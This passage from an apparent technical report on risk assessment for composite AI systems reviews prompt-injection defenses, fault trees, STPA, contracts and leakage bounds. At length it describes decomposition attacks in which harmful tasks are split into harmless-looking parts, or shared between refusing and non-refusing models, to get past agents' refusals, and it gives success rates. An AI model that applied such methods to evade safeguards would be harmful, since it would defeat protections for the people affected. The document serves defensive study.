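| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% |

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and an adaptive attacker might do better, so these results don't show that the newer models are safe.

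On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL, and a firm that already accepts that loss has little reason to leave the connections unprotected.

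### When an ordinary request becomes a forbidden plan

Prompt injection needs an outsider who can place text where the agent will read it. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, studies a case where the request comes from an employee with normal access. The request sounds routine, and a planning model divides it into steps for other agents. Each step looks acceptable, but together they break company policy. In one scenario, the steps retrieve customer records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service, which the policy forbids without a data protection agreement.

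The researchers wrote 14 such scenarios for finance, information security and human resources. A language model with about 20 billion parameters worded the requests and then wrote a three-step plan for each. Two safety classifiers screened every step. A separate model, the plan checker, read the whole plan and had to cite the policy clause that the plan broke. A scenario counted as a successful attack only if the request and all of its steps passed the classifiers, while both the plan checker and a second policy judge flagged the whole plan.

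The classifiers passed all 14 requests and all 42 steps, and 10 of the 14 plans (71%) met the definition of an attack. The figure was 44% when the researchers worded the requests. A smaller planning model reached 36%, partly because it produced plans for only nine scenarios. Ahad and colleagues conclude that better planners make the problem worse. They may be right, but both models were small by 2026 standards, and a much stronger planner might notice the policy violation.

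The paper reports that checking the whole plan caught all ten attacks and raised no false alarms. The perfect catch rate is partly circular, because a plan counted as an attack only if the checker had flagged it. Fixed data-flow rules give better evidence because they weren't used to define the attacks. Applied to whole plans, the rules flagged nine of the ten attacks and none of the eight harmless plans. Eight is a small sample, though, and a check that wrongly flags 30% of harmless plans would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight.

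The plan checker's confidence was also often too low for automatic rejection. Ahad and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.85, but the checker exceeded it on only four of the ten attacks. A person would have had to review the other six.

Data from Ahad and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that no better classifier for single steps could close the gap. When they asked a language model to look for violations in single steps, it found one in each of the 14 scenarios. A capable classifier for single steps might therefore have stopped many of these plans, though it might also have stopped more harmless ones. The agents were simulated, so the study does not show how often such plans would get through a real company's controls.

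Information-flow control would help with some of these cases, depending on its policy. FIDES was built to stop outsiders, and in its usual setting it lets an agent send restricted data if the decision to send came from a trusted context. An employee's request is trusted, so the customer records could leave the firm. Its designers describe a stricter setting that also requires every recipient to be an authorized reader, and a firm worried about its own staff should use it. Even the strict setting would not prevent the violation in the human resources scenarios where a manager may see each field but may not combine them to identify someone. For those, the firm needs a specific rule about combining the fields.

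Checking a whole plan also requires the agent to have one before it acts. CaMeL does, but many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Some 2026 systems make more use of plans. CaMeLoT verifies the plan before the agent runs it. *Soteria* (2026) describes a planner that builds large plans from smaller ones, such as one for canceling a booking and one for refunding it. Each small plan has a contract stating what the plan needs and what it guarantees, so the planner can reuse it like a tool. An assessor still has to find out which company policies these checks cover, because a plan can satisfy every contract and still break a rule that the contracts omit.

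## Estimate the risk of the whole from its parts

Testing an assembled system is slow and expensive, so an assessor who has a risk estimate for each component would like to calculate the risk of the whole from those estimates. This sometimes works. Suppose each of three components fails in 1% of cases, and harm can occur only if at least one of them fails. Harm then occurs in at most 1% + 1% + 1% = 3% of cases, even if the failures are related.

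This sum is reliable only if every harm begins with the failure of a part. In the payroll example, the database answers both queries correctly, so the chances of failure add up to 0%, but the analyst still learns a colleague's salary. Franco and Gershenson observe that a system of agents, taken together, is a bigger agent, which an assessor can always rate as a whole.

The component estimates may also be wrong for the joined system, because one part's output becomes another part's input. Suppose a vendor tests its scorer on correct records and finds that it misranks 1% of applicants. When the CV parser has misread a record, the scorer misranks 40%. If the parser misreads 5% of CVs, the scorer's error rate in the pipeline is

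$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.0295,$$

or about three times the vendor's figure.

Shared causes of failure matter most when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases and their misses are unrelated, 1% of harmful cases get past both. If both run on the same language model and miss the same cases, 10% get through, the same as with one check.

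### Three hiring stages that pass and a pipeline that fails

Components' rates can also combine into a bad overall rate when every component works as its maker described. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 hiring guidelines use a four-fifths rule (EEOC, 2024). If the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

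Suppose an employer uses one AI tool to screen CVs, another to score a test and a third to score interviews. Group B's pass rate is 90% of group A's at each stage.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Pass the CV screen | 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 (45%) | 90% |
| Pass the test | 2,500 (50%) | 2,025 (45%) | 90% |
| Pass the interview | 1,000 (40%) | 729 (36%) | 90% |
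| Whole pipeline | 10% | 7.29% | 72.9% |

Each tool meets the four-fifths guideline, but the pipeline fails it, because $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$.

This calculation assumes that applicants must pass all three stages in order, and that each pass rate counts only the people who reached that stage. Multiplying the rates is then exact, even if the stages' decisions are related. If each vendor instead tested its tool on the full pool of applicants, the result would depend on how much the tools agree. For example, if everyone who passed the strictest tool would also have passed the other two, the final ratio would stay at 90%.

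If all $n$ stages have the same ratio, that ratio must be at least $0.8^{1/n}$ for the whole to reach 80%. That is 92.8% for three stages and 97.8% for ten. A vendor that tests only its own tool can't know which figure to aim for, because the employer decides how many stages there are.

The EEOC guidelines deal with this by starting from the whole selection process, which they call the "bottom line". If it has an adverse impact, the employer should evaluate each component; otherwise, the agencies usually won't ask for that. An employer therefore gains nothing by dividing one stage into three. However, a stage with a ratio of 75% followed by one with a ratio of 120% gives a total of 90%, so the agencies might not examine the first stage even though it rejects a disproportionate share of one group.

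The guidelines also say that 80% is not an exact boundary. A ratio above 80% can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 80% may not if the numbers are small. For example, if each group has 100 applicants and the employer hires ten from one and seven from the other, the ratio is 70%, but chance could easily explain a difference of three people.

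The rule may not survive as federal policy. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion against the guidelines on 9 June 2026, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. The department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. But National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not change the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims. US employers therefore still have a reason to do the calculation. The same arithmetic applies to any threshold that a regulator checks one stage at a time.

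### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Most harms don't come with a pass rate for each stage, so the assessor first has to work out how the harm could happen. To build a fault tree, the assessor names one harmful outcome, called the top event, and works backwards through its causes to basic events that are simple enough to estimate. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. Real trees can be large. The 126 in *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose faults, average 140 nodes.

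Suppose the top event is that the hiring system rejects a qualified applicant whose CV nobody has read. Let $P$ mean that the parser misreads the CV (3% of applicants), $S$ that the scorer underrates a CV the parser read correctly (4%), and $R$ that no recruiter opens a low-ranked application (90%). Then

$$T = R \text{ AND } (P \text{ OR } S).$$

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, with no event to spare. This tree has two, $\{P, R\}$ and $\{S, R\}$. Both contain $R$, so having recruiters read some low-ranked applications would help with either kind of error. If recruiters' reading habits are unrelated to the errors, the system wrongly rejects

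$$0.9 \times (0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.04) \approx 6.2\%$$

of qualified applicants without anyone reading their CVs.

Cut sets also show when a backup is weaker than it looks. Suppose the vendor adds a second model that rereads low-ranked CVs and is expected to miss 10% of the parser's errors. This would reduce silent rejections caused by the parser from 2.7% of qualified applicants to 0.27%. But if both are built on the same language model, and that model can't read two-column CVs, the layout alone makes both fail. If all the parser's errors come from that layout, the rate stays at 2.7%.

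After an incident, an investigator can use the same tree to work backwards to its causes. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, show how to use minimal cut sets to find the actual causes of a failure.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using fault trees to study an AI company. They object that the method traces accidents to failures of individual parts and needs a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The objection about parts seems too strong, because an assessor can put ordinary events in a tree. The payroll leak is an AND gate over two correct answers, and Spera's two harmless capabilities can be combined in the same way. The main limitation of fault trees is that an assessor can only draw combinations they already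 suspect, so the method is better for calculating the risk from known dangers than for finding new ones.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is more useful for finding dangers that nobody has listed. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). The assessor needs to know who or what directs each part of the system, including the people, and then takes four steps:

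1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each instruction, ask whether it could be unsafe if someone omits it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe instruction could come about, and write a requirement that prevents it.

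In the hiring system, a recruiter sets the lowest score that earns an interview, and the vendor updates the scorer. Suppose an update makes the scorer more accurate but lowers most scores by ten points. If the recruiter keeps the old cut-off, the employer rejects many people it would have interviewed before the update. The scorer has improved and the recruiter has followed the policy, so a review of either alone would find nothing wrong. The control structure shows that no feedback about updates reaches the recruiter, which leads to a requirement that the employer recheck the cut-off before using a new version.

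Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic AI company from public documents, then applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside it. The method for reviewing early designs found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies on its own. For example, the documents describe controls such as access limits and sandboxes, but not who writes the policies that these controls enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a series of acceptable changes could loosen a policy without anyone assessing the total effect. The documents also identify someone who can expand a model's use, but nobody who can reduce it.

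Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have internal controls that its public documents don't mention. They also argue that ordinary model evaluations would miss these gaps, but they did not test this by reviewing the same system's components separately. The argument is still convincing, because testing a model can hardly reveal that nobody has the authority to withdraw it.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs safety analyses. The control structure includes the language model, the software that validates its work, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. The analysis found that the tool could email a report while validation errors were still unresolved, and could attribute two parts of one analysis to different model versions. The first failure can happen even when the validator detects the error, because the release gate doesn't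 wait for the validator.

STPA gives requirements that the assessor can trace to specific losses, but it doesn't give a probability. It also takes a lot of work and depends on judgment. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. An assessment that leaves a person or supplier out of the diagram will probably miss the dangers they introduce.

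### Assume-guarantee contracts

When different companies supply the parts, the assessor needs to compare what each supplier says about its own. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component does, provided that its surroundings meet certain conditions. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorized amount. If $A$ is the set of behaviors that fit the assumption and $G$ the set that fit the guarantee, a component with possible behaviors $B$ satisfies the contract when

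$$B \subseteq G \cup \overline{A}.$$

The component must meet the guarantee whenever the assumption is true. If the assumption is false, the component can do anything without breaking its contract.

To join two components, the assessor checks that the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumption. Suppose the parser's vendor guarantees correct dates for typed CVs, while the scorer's vendor assumes correct dates for all CVs. If the employer also accepts scans of handwritten CVs, the pipeline is unsafe even though both vendors meet their contracts. The assessor can find this mismatch by reading the two contracts, before anyone runs the software. The three CaMeL agents that leaked applicants' details had a similar mismatch between the coordinator and the messaging agent.

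Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a program that automatically checks contracts, either before an agent's tool call runs or later in a recorded session. It distinguishes a broken assumption from a broken guarantee, which would help an employer decide which supplier to contact. On four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with AI judges and other safeguards and added far less delay to each call. These results concern supervising an agent's own actions, and Xiao and colleagues call their work only a first step toward combining the contracts of several agents.

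Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, attach probabilities to contracts. Suppose three components run in order and a failure of any one causes harm. If $p_i$ is the probability that component $i$ keeps its guarantee, the probability that the whole is safe is

$$p_1 \times p_{2|1} \times p_{3|1,2} \;\ge\; p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2,$$

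where $p_{2|1}$ is the probability that the second component keeps its guarantee when the first has done so, and $p_{3|1,2}$ is the same for the third component after the first two. If each component alone is 95% reliable, the whole is at least 85% reliable. The figure is 85.7% if the failures are unrelated and 95% if they always happen together. Bensalem and colleagues therefore say that assuming unrelated failures is pessimistic when components share a model. That is right for a chain like this one, but it is dangerously optimistic for two checks that are supposed to back each other up.

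They also give a supposedly tighter lower limit, which adds the probability of each pair of components failing together. This formula is wrong as a lower limit. When the three 95% components always fail together, it gives

$$0.85 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.00,$$

or perfect safety, although the true figure is 95%. The expression is really an upper limit, so an assessor should not certify a system with it.

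The exact formula needs data on how the components perform together, which separate test reports don't contain. Bensalem and colleagues add that an assessor must estimate the probabilities again whenever someone replaces the underlying model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to manage such changes. If a payment provider changes its access policy, an assessor can find every contract whose proof depends on that policy. Combining contracts requires extra conditions, including isolation between the parts, so the method may not suit agents that share files or memory.

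### Limits on what several answers reveal

When the harm comes from what someone learns, the assessor can estimate how much a set of answers reveals. Glukhov, Han and colleagues developed a method for this in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a specific forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to work out a forbidden answer from outputs that may each be acceptable, and can partly succeed.

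Let $q$ be a forbidden question and $a^*$ its answer. The attacker gives $a^*$ the probability $p_0$ before using the model, and $p_k$ after collecting $k$ answers. The leakage of forbidden information is

$$L = p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{p_0}.$$

If several answers would be harmful to know, the assessor adds up this quantity for all of them. Suppose an attacker starts by guessing among four options, so $p_0 = 0.25$, and three harmless-looking replies raise the probability to $p_3 = 0.85$. The leakage is $0.85 \log_2 3.4 \approx 1.50$ bits. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.40, then to 0.60 and finally to 0.85, the leakage at the three steps is 0.27, 0.35 and 0.43 bits. A reviewer who measured each reply separately and added the results would get only 1.05 bits, almost a third less than the total.

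Because the logarithm is multiplied by $p_k$, the same proportional rise in probability counts for less when the resulting probability is low. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the leakage is about 2.85 bits for the first and 0.03 bits for the second.

The censorship condition limits the expected leakage over $k$ interactions to $\epsilon$. The limit must hold for the worst choice of $k$ questions and the worst prior beliefs among the attackers the provider has considered. This guarantee is stronger than a filter's because it does not depend on recognizing a bad question. But it covers only the forbidden questions on the provider's list, and because it limits an average, a lucky attacker may learn more than $\epsilon$.

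A provider often can't check every combination of $k$ questions, and an attacker can ask each one in a new conversation. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove what follows if the provider limits each interaction separately:

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\epsilon + \text{a term for dependence between the answers}.$$

The dependence term is zero in some cases, such as when the answers are independent given the attacker's prior beliefs. With a limit of 0.05 bits per answer, 20 answers could then leak at most 1 bit. To keep the same total for 1,000 answers, the provider would have to limit each one to 0.001 bits. The provider would also have to count the answers given to all of the attacker's accounts, and it may not know which accounts those are.

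Such limits make a model less useful to honest people. Glukhov and colleagues propose randomized response, in which the provider sometimes returns a random answer in place of the model's, much as a statistics office adds noise to published totals. Noise would protect the tenth employee's salary in the payroll example but make the totals less accurate for everyone. More generally, they prove that an honest user can learn at most $\epsilon$ plus two other amounts. One is the part of the user's question that would remain open to someone who already knew the forbidden answer. The other is what the reply reveals about permitted answers. If a hospital pharmacist and a poisoner need the same fact, the first amount is zero, and the provider can't fully inform the pharmacist without also informing the poisoner.

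The method is hard to apply outside an experiment because nobody can measure the probabilities a real attacker assigns to possible answers. Glukhov and colleagues used a language model as the attacker and multiple-choice questions as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, although experts did not consider those questions explicitly dangerous. The method also doesn't show whether the knowledge would enable someone to cause harm.

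### Systems with several agents

Estimates from parts are least reliable when several agents respond to one another. Bensalem and colleagues say their contracts don't cover this case, because approval from one human user doesn't certify the messages that other agents send. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes risks that don't arise when agents work alone, such as an error that spreads from one agent to the next.

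Agents can interfere with one another even when the people they work for are cooperative. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can make the group's results worse, because the agents may have different goals but share resources such as a computing cluster or a queue for code changes. Reviewing each agent separately would miss this, since each may serve its own user well.

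Some of these failures also take time to develop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting all the agents interact over many rounds in a controlled environment, configured as their operators will use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers consider how errors accumulate and test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. This is much more work than adding up component ratings, but there may be no easier reliable method for agents that adapt to one another.

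### Choosing a method

If the employer can measure the harm directly, as with selection rates, it should measure it across the whole pipeline and use figures for individual components only to find the cause of a problem. For other harms, the choice of method depends mainly on what the assessor already knows.

STPA is the best starting point when nobody is sure how the system could do harm, especially if people and software direct one another. Once the assessor can name the harm and its main causes, a fault tree shows which causes matter most. Contracts are useful when the parts come from several suppliers or change often, because they show which assumptions to recheck after an update. Leakage limits suit question-answering systems where a particular piece of knowledge is dangerous, but would add little to an assessment of a hiring tool.

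The methods also work in sequence. An assessor might use STPA to discover that the recruiter never hears about updates, add that event to a fault tree, and write a contract that requires the vendor to announce them. A small firm with three connected tools may need only a diagram, a page of assumptions and a test of the whole system.

Numerical risk estimates are trustworthy only when data support them. Carlucci and colleagues note that modelers can estimate some cyberattack risks step by step because they have a standard list of attack steps and decades of records. The researchers found nothing comparable for loss of control over AI. For that risk, giving a range or a plain description of the danger is more honest than giving a figure such as 0.3%.

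Several signs suggest that an assessment of a composite system is poor:

- It lists the components but not the connections between them.
- It gives the whole the average or highest rating of its parts, without saying what harm the parts could do together.
- It multiplies the miss rates of two checks without asking whether they share a model, a supplier or training data.
- It uses error rates that each vendor measured on clean inputs.
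- It counts a human reviewer as a perfect safeguard, although nobody has measured how many cases the reviewer reads or how many errors they catch.
- Every hazard it identifies is a fault in a single component.
- It has no list of changes, such as a new model version or an added tool, that would require a new assessment.

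## Test models and agents against divided tasks

Developers commonly test a model for misuse by giving it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. This reveals little about decomposition attacks, in which no single request needs to look harmful. The attacker in Glukhov and colleagues' work wanted forbidden knowledge, but other attackers may want a working program, an image or a change to a company's records.

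*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker who has a set of models, $\mathcal{M}$, and a test, $r$, with $r(o) = 1$ if an output $o$ is what the attacker wants. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model and writes a prompt using all the earlier answers. The attacker wins if an output passes the test within $N$ turns. Misuse of a single model is the special case in which $\mathcal{M}$ has one member.

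This definition is useful only if the attacker's own abilities are limited. Otherwise, someone who could write a malicious program unaided could ask a model to copy it out, and the copy would count as misuse in the experiment. Jones and colleagues argue that the limit is realistic when the attacker needs to automate the misuse, and so has to fix one strategy in advance, or when the models are better at the task than any person.

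### Four conditions for a valid test

The payroll example can illustrate what a test has to establish. Suppose the analyst asks an AI assistant for the two totals and subtracts one from the other. This is a genuine decomposition attack if four things are true:

1. The assistant refuses the whole task, which is to state the person's salary.
2. Each part is acceptable alone. Analysts ask for department totals every day.
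3. The parts together suffice, because subtraction gives the exact salary.
4. The analyst could not have managed without the assistant.

If the assistant would have stated the salary when asked, the two totals are not evidence about the effect of division. The benchmark MT-AgentRisk has this problem because its tasks were taken from other test sets and then divided. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested three agents on it. They completed 30% to 33% of the tasks when given them whole and 45% to 51% when the same tasks were divided, so division added 13 to 21 percentage points.

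An openly harmful part can mislead the tester whether the model refuses it or accepts it. If the model refuses, the tester may conclude that it resists decomposition attacks, when it has only recognized an ordinary bad request. If the model accepts, the tester has found a gap in its normal refusals but may mistake it for a weakness to decomposition. The developer might then build a system that monitors many requests together when a better filter on single requests would have solved the problem.

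Testers also need to inspect the finished program or the changed database to tell whether an attack succeeded, because a model can accept every part of a task and still fail to complete it. In experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 48% of the divided tasks, although it refused no part of 83% of them. Counting every task without a refusal as a successful attack would have overstated the harm by more than half.

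Finally, if the analyst could have read the salary on a public register, the assistant fails the test for a disclosure that would have happened anyway. Ruling this out takes more work than checking the other conditions, because the tester has to decide what other resources the attacker has. These include other models, which the attacker can use on the divided task as well as the whole one.

### Combinations of safe models

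Jones and colleagues studied attackers who combine a capable frontier model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that anyone can download, which rarely refuses but often can't do the work. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so an attacker can give the difficult part to the frontier model and the harmful part to the weaker one.

The researchers divided tasks in two ways. In manual division, a person decides in advance which work goes to which model. In automated division, the weaker model proposes harmless tasks for the frontier model and then uses the solutions. Automated division matters for tasks that people find hard to split.

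They used manual division for working programs that contain a deliberate security flaw and for realistic explicit images. They used automated division for hacking scripts and for tweets meant to lower someone's opinion of a politician. To check that the gain came from combining models, they also had each model attempt the whole task alone and, in most cases, do all the divided parts by itself. The table gives the better of those two results for each model.

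| Task | Models | Weaker model alone | Frontier model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Images of everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
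| Images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Images of yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 12% | 1% | 54% |

The pair of Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus meets all four conditions best. Opus refused, Llama 2 failed even when it did both halves of the work, and the two together succeeded on 128 of 300 tasks. The case for Mixtral is much weaker because it produced flawed code about a quarter of the time by itself, and chance could explain the six points it gained from Opus. Mixtral did no better with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest frontier model tested, than it did alone.

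Splitting a task sometimes helped even when one model did all the parts. Haiku wrote 3.8% of the hacking scripts when asked directly and 10.8% when it also did the related harmless tasks. Comparing only whole requests with combinations of models would have made some of that improvement appear to come from the second model.

All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the percentages don't apply to current models. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because a stronger model on either side of the pair usually raised the success rate. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest frontier model in the study, was the best partner for four of the five weaker models on flawed code. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from a few models of one generation. A weaker model that improves enough will no longer need a partner, as Mixtral's results already suggest.

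### DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues tested newer models, acting as agents with access to a simulated company's software. Unlike earlier benchmarks, their DecompBench uses tasks designed to be divided. They wanted every task to be harmful as a whole but made up of harmless parts, to need several dependent steps, and to be too difficult for a weak model that doesn't refuse requests.

The researchers began with a catalog of 335 actions that an agent could take in the company's systems, such as querying a database, posting a message or changing a file. None of these actions is harmful in itself. They then wrote 101 seed tasks by hand in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with evidence. Each seed is a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others.

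A program filled in the steps with suitable actions from the catalog, and a language model rejected graphs that no real attacker would plausibly follow. Another model described each task's goal without listing the steps. The researchers checked every result by hand. The final benchmark has 253 tasks, which use an average of 2.6 of the company's services and a maximum of seven.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, divided the tasks into 1,522 parts, or about six per task. Three guard models, which label text as harmless or harmful, then rated each part without seeing the rest of its task. They labeled 96.5%, 97.0% and 97.3% of the parts harmless on average. A human annotator agreed with each guard model on at least 94% of a sample of 150 parts.

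These figures apply to parts, and a guard gets about six chances to notice each task. If a guard flags 3% of parts at random, the share of tasks with at least one flagged part is

$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 17\%.$$

So a stateless safeguard might interrupt one task in six, which is more than the 3% suggests but still leaves most of the attacks uninterrupted. The guards also checked only the wording of each part, and a safeguard that could see what the agent was doing in the company's systems might have flagged parts more often.

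Seven agents attempted every task both as a single request and as a series of parts, with the conversation cleared after each part. Clearing it imitates an attacker who uses a different account for every part. Changes to the company's files and databases remained, so later parts could build on earlier ones. The researchers counted a divided task as refused if the agent declined any part of it, and as completed only if every required change had been made.

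| Agent | Refused, whole (%) | Refused, divided (%) | Completed, whole (%) | Completed, divided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

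Six of the agents refused about nine in ten tasks when given them whole, but none of those six refused more than one in six when the tasks were divided. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model with public weights, refused few tasks in either form.

The table doesn't show that the newest models are much safer when a task is divided. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate on the divided tasks was 11 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its completion rate was 20 points lower, so refusals can't explain the whole difference. Kothamasu and colleagues reviewed the records and attribute the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 to overthinking. Across the seven agents, refusals account for 3% to 32% of the unfinished divided tasks. In the rest, the agent tried and made a mistake, such as sending a badly formed command.

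In 57% of the cases where GPT-5-mini failed because of a mistake, its first error came in the last third of the parts. By then the agent had done much of what the attacker wanted. Developers should not rely on such errors for protection, since they will probably become rarer as agents improve.

The researchers ran the three smaller models three times and found little variation, then ran the other four only once to save money. The gap between results on whole and divided tasks is far too large to come from chance, but small differences between the larger agents might disappear with repeated runs.

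### Why division makes a task easier

DecompBench does not show how much of the increase in completed tasks comes from avoiding refusals. GPT-5-mini refused 88% of the undivided tasks and completed none of the other 12%, which amounted to about 90 attempts over three runs. If refusals had been the only obstacle, it should have completed some of them.

Qwen's results support the same conclusion. It completed about 21% of the whole tasks it did not refuse, compared with 33% for divided tasks. A divided task comes with a plan, and each part demands less of the agent, which Kothamasu and colleagues also give as a reason for the high success rates. An ordinary employee who breaks a long job into short requests would probably see a similar benefit.

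A tester could separate the two effects by giving the agents harmless tasks of similar difficulty, both whole and divided. If division raised completion from 30% to 60% on these tasks, an equal rise on harmful tasks that the agent had agreed to attempt would not be due to weaker refusals. The distinction affects which defense would help, because better recognition of harmful purposes can keep an agent from being misled but can't stop a good plan from helping it complete the task.

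### From a benchmark score to real harm

Nobody attacked a real target in either study, and language models wrote many of the test tasks. For the flawed code and hacking scripts, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus for challenging problems and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. They say that hiring security experts to label all 12,000 code samples would have cost too much, and that some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They also argue that the attacks were never tuned to get better scores from GPT-4, and that a jump from about 3% to 43% is too large to be explained by its judging errors.

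This is a good answer if GPT-4 makes similar mistakes when judging every model, but a weaker one if it rates polished code too highly, because the combined attack starts from the frontier model's work. The image experiment reduces this concern because the researchers labeled those images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which models had made them, and the combinations still did best.

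The tweet experiment can't support a conclusion about persuasion, because GPT-4 played the readers and the tweet histories came from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. The combination of models improved on the single models by 5% when the tweets targeted one simulated reader and by 33% for two. Jones and colleagues accept that the experiment is entirely synthetic, but they argue that, apart from the tweets, it matches what a real attacker might do and suggests that combinations of models could enable manipulation.

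Automated judgment is a smaller problem in DecompBench. Fixed rules decide 75% of its checkpoints, for example by testing whether a particular row is in a database. A language model helps decide the other 25%, or about one checkpoint per task. It agreed with a human on 91% of a sample, although the human was one of the researchers. Even if every disagreement had turned a failure into a success, that would account for roughly nine of GPT-5-mini's 68 points.

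A larger gap between DecompBench and real harm is that its agents already have access to the company's systems. An outsider would first need to get that access, and an insider would have to avoid being noticed by colleagues and security staff. Kothamasu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not capture all attacker behavior or practical constraints. They cite real incidents, including a 2025 espionage campaign, as evidence that attackers already divide their work. Those incidents make the threat credible, but they don't establish how often attacks like the benchmark's would succeed.

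### Help the attacker could get elsewhere

A model's contribution to harm is the difference it makes to an attacker who already has other resources:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success with everything else}).$$

The measured increase can depend heavily on which other models the attacker is assumed to have. On flawed code, Claude 3 Opus raised Llama 2 70B's success rate by 39 percentage points. But an attacker who could download Llama 2 could also download Mixtral, which succeeded 25.3% of the time without help. The best combination in the study reached 49.7%, so for an attacker with access to all five weaker models, the frontier models added about 24 points, which is still a serious increase.

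DecompBench tested whether attackers need a capable agent by giving the whole tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model modified to remove its refusals. The model refused none of the tasks but didn't complete any of them. This rules out using that very weak model on whole tasks, but attackers might still succeed by giving it the divided tasks, a test Kothamasu and colleagues did not report, or by downloading a stronger model.

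The agents in the table include two such models. GLM-5.3 has public weights and completed 53% of the divided tasks, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. On these averages, an attacker who can run GLM-5.3 would gain nothing by switching to either model, although switching to GPT-5-mini would raise the completion rate by about 15 percentage points. Averages may hide tasks that only one agent can complete, and GLM-5.3 takes a lot of hardware to run. But an attacker who runs a model privately avoids monitoring by its developer and can weaken the model's refusals with further training.

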